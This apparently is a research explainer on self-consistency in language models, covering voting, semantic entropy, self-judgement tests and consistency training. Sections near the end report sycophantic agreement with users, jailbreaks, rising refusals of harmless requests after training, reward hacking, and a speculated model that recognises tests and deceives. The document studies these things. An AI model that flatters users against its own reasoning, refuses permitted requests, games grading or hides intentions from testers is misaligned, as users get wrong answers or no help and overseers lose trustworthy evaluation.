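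Whether a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model solves the juggler problem in 40% of samples. The table gives the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

| The other 60% of samples | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give different wrong answers | 40% | 71% | 96% |
| All answer 8 | 40% | 32% | 27% |

With enough samples, voting selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right, so it removes random variation but doesn't correct a bias toward a wrong answer.

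*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting helped on some questions and hurt on others when two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time, voting moves its accuracy on that question towards zero, a loss of up to 30 points. If it picks the right option 45% of the time and each wrong option less often, voting moves its accuracy towards 100%, a gain of up to 55 points.

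The two percentages mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. The most frequent answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and about 69% for Llama, and voting lowers accuracy on almost any such question.

### Voting with current models

Strong models gain less from voting because they make fewer errors and tend to repeat the ones they make. On 1,037 law school admission questions in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a vote over five samples raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 answers without introducing any errors. On the questions it still missed, the model usually chose the same wrong option all five times. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains from voting on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse with many samples.

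Reasoning seems to contribute to this repetition. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing their parameters, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives the wrong answers 8, 8, 8 and 2 to the juggler problem, three of the six possible pairs match, so the value is 0.5.

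This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes and five benchmarks). For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500, voting over eight samples eliminated about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning.

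When the majority vote among a model's sampled answers is wrong, often none of the samples is correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models attempt 150 competition problems 16 times each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, none of the 16 samples was correct, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have failed.

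Ma and Zhang then collected eight more attempts and overruled the vote if at least six of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the result. When the attempts were instead programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, they corrected about 2.6 votes per 100 and replaced no correct answers with wrong ones. The gain is small, and the experiment doesn't isolate its cause, but agreement between different methods is probably better evidence that an answer is right than more repetitions of one method.

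### How far to trust an answer the model keeps giving

Developers also use agreement as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this measure with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which reasoned step by step, 28% of such answers were wrong.

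Answers with high agreement are more likely to be true. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), they were correct 42% to 83% of the time, which was 1.2 to 3.6 times the base rate.

A model's repeated answers to a multiple-choice question sometimes agree on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions.

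A smaller check on Claude models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy of 58% is surprisingly low for such a recent model, and some of the errors may be in the answer key. Ding mentions a question where the listed answer is B but all four models compared answered D.

Checking an answer with a different model helps, but both models may make the same mistake. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap on open questions. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The figures differ partly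 because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Ding counted only those that both models got wrong. Two wrong answers are also more likely to match when there are only four options than when the question is open.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but not for sentences, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The entropy over the groups measures how widely the answers are spread across meanings.

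Suppose a model says ten times when the bridge opened, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1936. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant 1932. A method that treated each wording as a separate answer would get 3.32 bits in both cases. This version uses only counts, while the standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

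Semantic entropy can be high even when answers don't contradict each other. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the model's answer as uncertain.

The usual score for such methods is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

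Later results vary widely. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the model and subject. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 0.88 on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports only 0.69 for the same model on trivia, but this estimate is very uncertain because the model answered just 12 of 200 questions correctly. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark.

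Sampling may not always be worth the extra computation. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) found that similarity between a model's samples scored 0.79 on trivia, while the probability the model assigned to a single answer scored 0.84. These later tests mostly used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

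Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues tested this limit by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because the entropy is 0 when every sample means the same thing, and no correct answer can have lower entropy than that.

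Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between responses, but about as many that they repeated. If this trend continues, a growing share of better models' errors will be ones that checking for agreement can't reveal. A probe trained on the model's internal activity detected repeated errors better, with scores of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93.

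### Models that judge their own work

A model can also produce something to a specification and then judge whether it meets that specification. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, call agreement between the two steps generator-evaluator self-consistency. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key for what the model has produced. They use twelve tests of three kinds:

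- Edited questions (two tests). For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer it.
- Explanations (four tests). For example, the model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, and then judges whether the reasoning is incomplete.
- Examples and properties (six tests). For example, the model lists examples of a concept and then judges whether they are all valid.

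In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all three attributes.

Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the researchers correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With five options, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so 60% agreement corrected for chance is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On a yes-or-no test, guessing succeeds 50% of the time, so the same 60% agreement becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2.

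Mancoridis and Hitzig collected 3,951 results from ten models on 491 concepts. Average agreement ranged from 0.91, for recognising that a list contained a wrong attribute, to −0.08, for recognising incomplete reasoning. It was 0.40 for "none of the above". When they ran 200 cases five times each, 92% of the runs on average matched the most common verdict, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement.

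The correction doesn't account for a tendency to say yes. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, even when the question is whether an example is invalid, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work.

The tests can also penalise a correct judgement. Suppose a model is asked for incomplete reasoning but writes an adequate explanation. If it later calls the explanation adequate, the result counts as inconsistent, even though its only mistake was failing to write the incomplete reasoning it was asked for.

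### The clinical result

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with medical mistakes from the dataset in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). In one case, a patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it might be anxiety. The model's answer covers anxiety at length and includes advice on when to seek emergency care, but only as a side issue. The medical experts considered this a serious safety gap.

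Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated and its average consistency on the twelve tests. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × consistency,

where exam accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the concept. The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more mistakes. An increase of 0.2 in consistency, about one standard deviation, multiplies the odds by 1.25. That would raise a repetition rate of 70% to about 74%.

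This result comes from very few models. The study tested ten for consistency, but the clinical part seems to cover only nine. The researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro when its service closed, and the 440 pairs of model and concept they analysed fit nine models and 49 concepts (9 × 49 = 441), although an appendix still gives ten models. The association also holds only between models. Within a model, greater consistency on a concept was not clearly associated with more mistakes on it (β₂ = 0.147, p = 0.66).

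The comparison therefore has closer to nine independent data points than to 440. Correcting for this raises the p-value from less than one in a million to 0.036, though the standard correction is unreliable with so few models. Leaving out the test of incomplete reasoning raises the p-value further, to 0.236.

The choice of mistakes matters too. Proniakin and colleagues had language models play doctors and patients. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the doctors' mistakes and wrote a patient's message to provoke each one again. The researchers kept a mistake only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it. If neither did, they could make the message harder and try again. Of 7,010 mistakes, 3,390 passed this filter. Medical experts reviewed 299 of those and confirmed 211 as valid and distinct.

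The dataset excludes mistakes that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro makes, which puts these two models at a disadvantage. GPT-5 still had the second-best score of 12 models, with 44% correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20%. The dataset measures how vulnerable models are to these particular mistakes, and a different selection could change the ranking.

Mancoridis and Hitzig call their analysis observational, so something else could cause both high consistency and clinical mistakes. For example, a model inclined to say yes would do well on most of the consistency tests, and it might also agree with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. If that inclination caused the mistakes, making the model more consistent without making it more inclined to say yes would not make it more dangerous. The absence of a clear association within models fits this kind of explanation better than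 one in which consistency itself causes mistakes. A causal test would have to change one model's consistency and measure its mistakes before and after.

### Whether a careful author should be consistent

Full consistency may not be rational. The philosopher David Makinson gave the standard example in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked every claim in a book and stands by each one, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. If the book makes 100 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The author should expect about five errors. The statement in the preface is better supported than any single claim in the book, but the statement and the claims cannot all be true.

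Some philosophers, including Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley, accept the inconsistency. They hold that a person can rationally believe each claim without believing that all of them are true together. Critics object that arguments work by combining premises, and that showing someone's beliefs to be inconsistent would no longer refute them. But the risk of combining premises grows with their number. If two premises each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that both are true is at least 90%, so a short argument adds little risk, but an argument with 100 such premises is unsafe.

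Another reply replaces belief with degrees of confidence. An author can consistently be 95% confident in each claim and 0.6% confident in all of them together, without being open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. David Christensen has argued that logic constrains degrees of confidence, and that all-or-nothing beliefs need not be consistent. Degrees of confidence explain the author's state of mind, but books and model answers consist mostly of unqualified statements, and readers still have to decide which ones to act on.

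Hannes Leitgeb proposes that an author who publishes a book is committed only to the vast majority of its claims being true. This is compatible with a preface admitting that the book contains errors. The drawback is that a reader who looks up a single date in the book can no longer assume that the author vouches for it.

Whichever reply is right, deleting the preface would make the book consistent without making any of its claims more accurate, and would remove a warning that is very probably true. Direct contradictions are still unreasonable, however, because nobody can reasonably be 95% sure both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it opened in 1934.

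The 0.6% figure also depends on the claims being independent. Clustered errors make a flawless result more likely, as they do in long tasks. If all 100 claims came from one source with a 95% chance of being entirely right and a 5% chance of being entirely wrong, the whole book would have a 95% chance of being true, and its author would have no good reason to say that it contains errors. A model's mistakes are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully linked, since one misunderstanding can affect several claims.

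Chatbots often come with a general disclaimer such as "This answer may contain mistakes." This doesn't contradict the answer, because an answer that may contain mistakes can turn out to have none. But if the disclaimer is "Some of the claims above are false," it and the claims can't all be true. When the answer makes many claims, this disclaimer is still compatible with each of them separately, but when there is only one claim, the disclaimer directly contradicts it.

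If a model's samples are split between 1932 and 1934 for an opening date, saying that the date is uncertain would be more useful than a disclaimer that appears on every answer, because the reader would then know what to check.

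## Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training changes a model by rewarding compatible responses to related inputs, whereas majority voting and revising contradictory sentences correct only the model's output. This training has made small models more consistent and some models less sycophantic, but it can also spread unwanted behavior from one kind of prompt to another.

### Scoring two responses together

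Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary training misses clashes between responses because it scores each response alone. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to maximise

Σ log p(y | x),

the total log-probability of the example responses y given their prompts x. In reinforcement learning they maximise the average reward, but each reward still depends on one prompt and one response. Suppose a grader scores answers by how helpful they look, and gives 0.9 both to an answer that dates a bridge to 1932 and to one that dates it to 1934. The total is 1.8, the same as if the answers had agreed.

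If a model gives two different dates for the same event, a grader that knew the correct date would mark at least one of them wrong, so ordinary training does penalise some contradictions indirectly. The argument for training consistency directly is therefore strongest where nobody knows the correct answer. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could emerge from ordinary training with enough data, but think developers have nearly used up the available text. Newer models seem more consistent than older ones, so ordinary training evidently helps, though it hasn't solved the problem.

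Their alternative is a consistency function, which scores a set of inputs x and responses y together:

φ(x, y) = 1[R(x) → S(y)] − 1.

R is a relation between the inputs, such as "these are paraphrases", and S is the relation that the responses should then have, such as "these mean the same". The bracket is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it doesn't. So φ is −1 when the inputs satisfy R but the responses don't satisfy S, and 0 otherwise, including whenever the inputs are unrelated.

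### A paraphrase pair and a contradictory pair

Suppose a model answers two wordings of the juggler problem. It gives the correct answer, 4, in 80% of samples for the first wording and 50% for the second, and otherwise answers 8. Independent answers to the two wordings match half the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), so the average of φ is −0.5. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to use this average.

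- Hard constraint: only versions of the model with an average of 0 are allowed. Here the model would have to give the same answer to both wordings every time. Ordinary training can't easily impose such a rule, so developers can instead apply it when the model is in use, by drawing both answers and discarding pairs that clash. Of the surviving pairs, 80% say 4 and 20% say 8.
- Weighted penalty: developers maximise the ordinary objective plus λ times the average of φ, where λ sets how much consistency counts. In the example, the penalty pushes the second wording towards 4, because the first wording mostly gets that answer.
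- Projection: developers find the consistent set of responses closest to what the model already produces, and train the model towards it. In practice they usually generate responses, throw away those that clash, and fine-tune on the rest. (The published formula adds the distance to a quantity that training maximises, which would push the model away from consistency. It should subtract it.)

If fine-tuning reproduced the surviving pairs exactly, the model would answer 4 to both wordings 80% of the time after one round, 94% after two and 99.6% after three. Like majority voting, this procedure strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers, so a model that started out favouring 8 by the same margin would become almost certain of 8.

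Suppose the model has to mark two contradictory statements, "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1934", as true or false.

| Verdicts | φ if the verdicts must be opposite | φ if they must not both be "true" |
|---|---|---|
| True, true | −1 | −1 |
| True, false | 0 | 0 |
| False, true | 0 | 0 |
| False, false | −1 | 0 |

The middle column is Pres and colleagues' rule, which is too strict when both statements are false. The weaker rule can instead make the model less likely to label a true statement "true". Suppose the model labels 1932 "true" in 70% of samples and 1934 "true" in 60%. It labels both "true" 42% of the time, so the average of φ is −0.42. After those pairs are discarded, 1932 is labelled "true" in 48% of the remaining pairs and 1934 in 31%. Training on these pairs therefore makes the model less likely to label either date "true", including the right one, and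 further rounds lower both figures again.

### Why consistency needs an accuracy term

A model that answers "No" to everything passes every paraphrase test, because its answers always match. It also never marks two contradictory statements as true. Only some consistency tests catch it, such as negation tests, where it denies both that a statement is true and that it is false. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to optimise consistency together with an ordinary training objective.

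Suppose each correct answer earns one point and each contradiction subtracts λ points. On a pair of paraphrased questions whose answer is yes, a model that always says "No" scores 0, and a model that answers both correctly scores 2 because of the accuracy term. But a model that gets only one right scores 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, that is worse than getting both wrong, so a model that can't yet answer both correctly will score higher by changing its correct answer to match the wrong one.

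An accuracy term can't help with questions that have no answer key, and it does harm where the key is wrong. Developers can instead penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This discourages the model from answering "No" to everything, but it also discourages it from correcting its original errors.

### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

A bank's customers may use different words to ask how to close a savings account, but the bank will want to give them all the same instructions. Its chatbot probably uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents and the model writes an answer from them. Rewording the question can change which documents the search finds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The documents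 found for two paraphrases overlapped by only 33%, and the answers agreed in content 78% of the time. When the model got the same documents for every paraphrase, agreement rose to 89%, so about half of the disagreement remained.

The paper's training method, Con-RAG, takes six paraphrases of a question and samples four answers to each. The reward for an answer is its average similarity to answers to the other paraphrases, measured roughly by how many words they share. Comparing each answer with all 20 answers to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so the researchers compare it with only three, for a total of 72. For questions with short answers, they add an equally weighted reward for accuracy. For questions with long answers, they use no answer key and add only a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

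| Question set | Answers that agree in content (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56 → 77 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37 → 45 |
| 2Wiki | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28 → 39 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8 → 23 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74 → 78 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61 → 59 |

The accuracy figures use exact match for short answers and a model judge for long ones. On MuSiQue, 72% of answer pairs agreed after training, but only 23% to 31% of answers were correct, depending on the measure. Most of the matching answers must therefore have been wrong.

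The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the agreement reward, since the accuracy reward also improves the answers. A separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, tried each reward alone and both together. With the accuracy reward alone, 54% of answers were exactly right and 75% of pairs agreed. With the agreement reward alone, the figures were 51.5% and 79%, and with both they were 60% and 82%.

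*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead. The model learns to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that it would choose the same option for the paraphrase. Choi tested this with questions in three wordings, shuffling the options eight times for each. The published score is based on how much a model's accuracy varies between the three wordings. The table converts it back into the average standard deviation, where 0 means the wording made no difference to accuracy.

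| Model and subject | Accuracy | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.781 → 0.798 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.738 → 0.685 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.344 → 0.405 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 0.802 → 0.821 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.942 → 0.951 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

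Variation fell in five of the six cases. The exception was Mistral on mathematics, where variation rose slightly but accuracy improved. Llama's answers in mathematics varied less after training but were also less accurate. Before training, Mistral varied much less than Llama on mathematics, even though it got only 34% right. Low variation can occur with low accuracy because a model that fails on every wording of a question has no variation.

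Llama's large improvement also comes partly from how Choi selected the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was reliable for some wordings and not for others, so almost any change to that model would make it look steadier on them. The other two models, which Choi did not use to select questions, improved by much less.

### Training on what a fact implies

Paraphrases test only whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for also making a model's answers to different questions logically consistent. It starts with a statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be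 true. The method then finds the most probable logically consistent way to label the statements true or false, and fine-tunes the model on those labels.

For example, the model might write that a bridge opened in 1932 and give this statement a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.9 to the implied statement that the bridge was open in 1940, and 0.8 to the contradictory statement that it opened in 1934. If the original statement is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108. If the original is false, the other two can both be true, which scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. The second score is higher, so the method marks the original statement as false.

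This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, now an old model, from 71.7% to 83.5% on a set of factual claims, with no outside information. Without the step that picks a consistent combination, accuracy was 77.5%. The researchers also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "the actress Zendaya grew up in Scotland". The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome. The rows for "both false" and "both verdicts wrong" are calculated from the published accuracy.

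| Verdicts on the pair | Before training | Trained on contradictions only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "true" | 34.4 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Both "false" | 18.4 | 36.8 | 27.6 |
| Both verdicts correct | 36.8 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| Both verdicts wrong | 10.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Training on contradictions alone doubled the share of pairs in which the model rejected both claims. Much of the fall in the first row, which Akyürek and colleagues report as a gain in coherence, came from the model saying "false" more often, as in the example of the two bridge dates. With the full method, the model did this less and got slightly more pairs right.

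Training on implications also helped the model use new facts. After fine-tuning on ten invented facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences. When the training included consequences that the model had worked out by combining the facts with related knowledge, it answered 41.7% correctly. With 1,000 facts, the best version of the method reached only 15.4%. The method also weakened the reversal curse. After training on the names of celebrities' parents, the model could name the child from the parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy at naming the parent from the child fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

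If the first statement comes from a trusted source, its consequences are probably true as well. But if the model generated that statement, the method can turn one falsehood into several that support each other. The researchers warn that the method may perpetuate hallucinations this way.

### Explanations that predict the model's behaviour

A model's account of its own reasoning can also contradict its behavior. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. As in other hint tests, the model reasons and answers with a hint in the prompt. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence and trains on the new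 version.

With GPT-OSS-120B and a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected the influence of a hint in 87% of cases after training, up from 12%. It falsely reported an influence in less than 3% of cases, so it hadn't simply learned to report one every time. On four sets of questions, a score that combines both kinds of error improved by 31 to 48 points. The training also worked for kinds of hint that it hadn't included.

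The method helped much less with other changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". Predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and on two of the four sets they improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess, not because its reasoning was more informative. The method barely helped with hints against an option, where the combined score rose from 53 to 57. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

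A model trained this way can still follow the hint, because the training targets agreement between its explanation and its answer. In one example, a user had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and suggested that this wasn't morally unacceptable. The trained model reasoned that it was unacceptable, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her. Its explanation now matches its behaviour, but it would still give a different answer to a user with a different view. Removing sycophancy requires consistency between users, which is a separate training target.

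### When consistency spreads bad behaviour

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. A second method trains the model to have the same internal activity for both prompts, instead of the same words.

Training on the words made all five models less sycophantic. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Accuracy on plain questions rose by up to 1.8 points for the four Gemma models and fell by 1.2 points for Gemini.

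Irpan and colleagues used the same approach against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one small set of prompts and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Every training example was a refusal, and they expect that adding harmless examples would fix this problem.

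Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, got the opposite result for sycophancy when they used the same two methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Training on the words raised sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average, but with only 20 runs, the increase could be due to chance. Training on internal activity raised it by 18.8 points and reduced it in only 10% of runs. Five other methods, which train the model on answers it has selected or revised itself, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

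Most of the difference comes from the starting models. Both methods train a model to respond to prompts containing an opinion as it does to plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with normal models, which mostly answer plain questions honestly. Africa and Mani note that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied were often sycophantic too. In one of their examples, the plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The answer could be sycophantic only if the model praises the user whatever the prompt. This is plausible, because Africa and Mani describe these models' outputs as a rigid template of validation and praise.

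Their other results support this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without the usual instruction training, but had almost no effect (−0.2 points) on instruction-trained versions. Irpan and colleagues had also warned that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only examples where the model's original behaviour was safe.

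Consistency training often reduced other faults. Training on internal activity cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, by 55 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that stays the same, such as sycophancy. Part of the benefit may not come from consistency, because reward hacking also fell by 7.1 points when models trained on their own answers without any selection. Sycophancy hardly changed in that case.

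Compliance with harmful requests also rose, even though the training didn't target it. The average score on one test went from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. It is unclear whether training for consistency or fine-tuning in general caused the increase, because the same measurement is missing for models trained on unselected answers.

### Objections and replies

One practical objection is that the method only replaces one difficult task with another, because somebody has to specify how answers should be related and find suitable inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, and that language models can do the judging. This is true of short answers, but in long texts the judging models miss many contradictions and report false ones, and the model being trained may learn to exploit these mistakes.

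They concede that consistency may reduce ability on tasks that need flexibility, and call this an open question. They would accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose explanations were reliable. The average losses have mostly been small so far, but Llama's five-point drop in mathematics and Gemini's refusals of harmless requests are enough to matter.

Another objection is that larger models and more data have often outperformed structure that researchers designed by hand. Pres and colleagues answer that their approach can benefit from scale too, because it constrains what a model does, not how it is built. But special training will matter less if larger models become consistent without it.

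The most speculative objection is that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of what it is and how people treat it. That could help it recognise when developers are testing it, and pursue a harmful goal more effectively. Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive. They recommend continued tests for deception, and argue that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report a deceptive intention. Their argument depends on the training working on deceptive models. Africa and Mani didn't test any, but consistency training tended to strengthen coherent behaviours in their experiments, and they expect deception to be one.

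Consistency training can also remove variety that people want. Suppose a model has ten equally likely plots for a story, and a developer rewards it for giving the same response to two wordings of the request. Its two responses match 10% of the time, so the average of φ is −0.9, and the model can reach 0 only by always telling the same story. Con-RAG's reward for shared words creates similar pressure, and the word overlap between its answers to ELI5 questions rose from 8.6 to 14.6 out of 100. Irpan and colleagues noticed that training on a model's words seemed to make its refusals less varied than training on its internal activity did.

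Uniform responses would suit a bank but not a novelist. The consistency function can accommodate both because it scores only the relation the developer specifies. For a story, that relation could cover only what the request fixes, such as the length and the hero's name, and leave the plot free.
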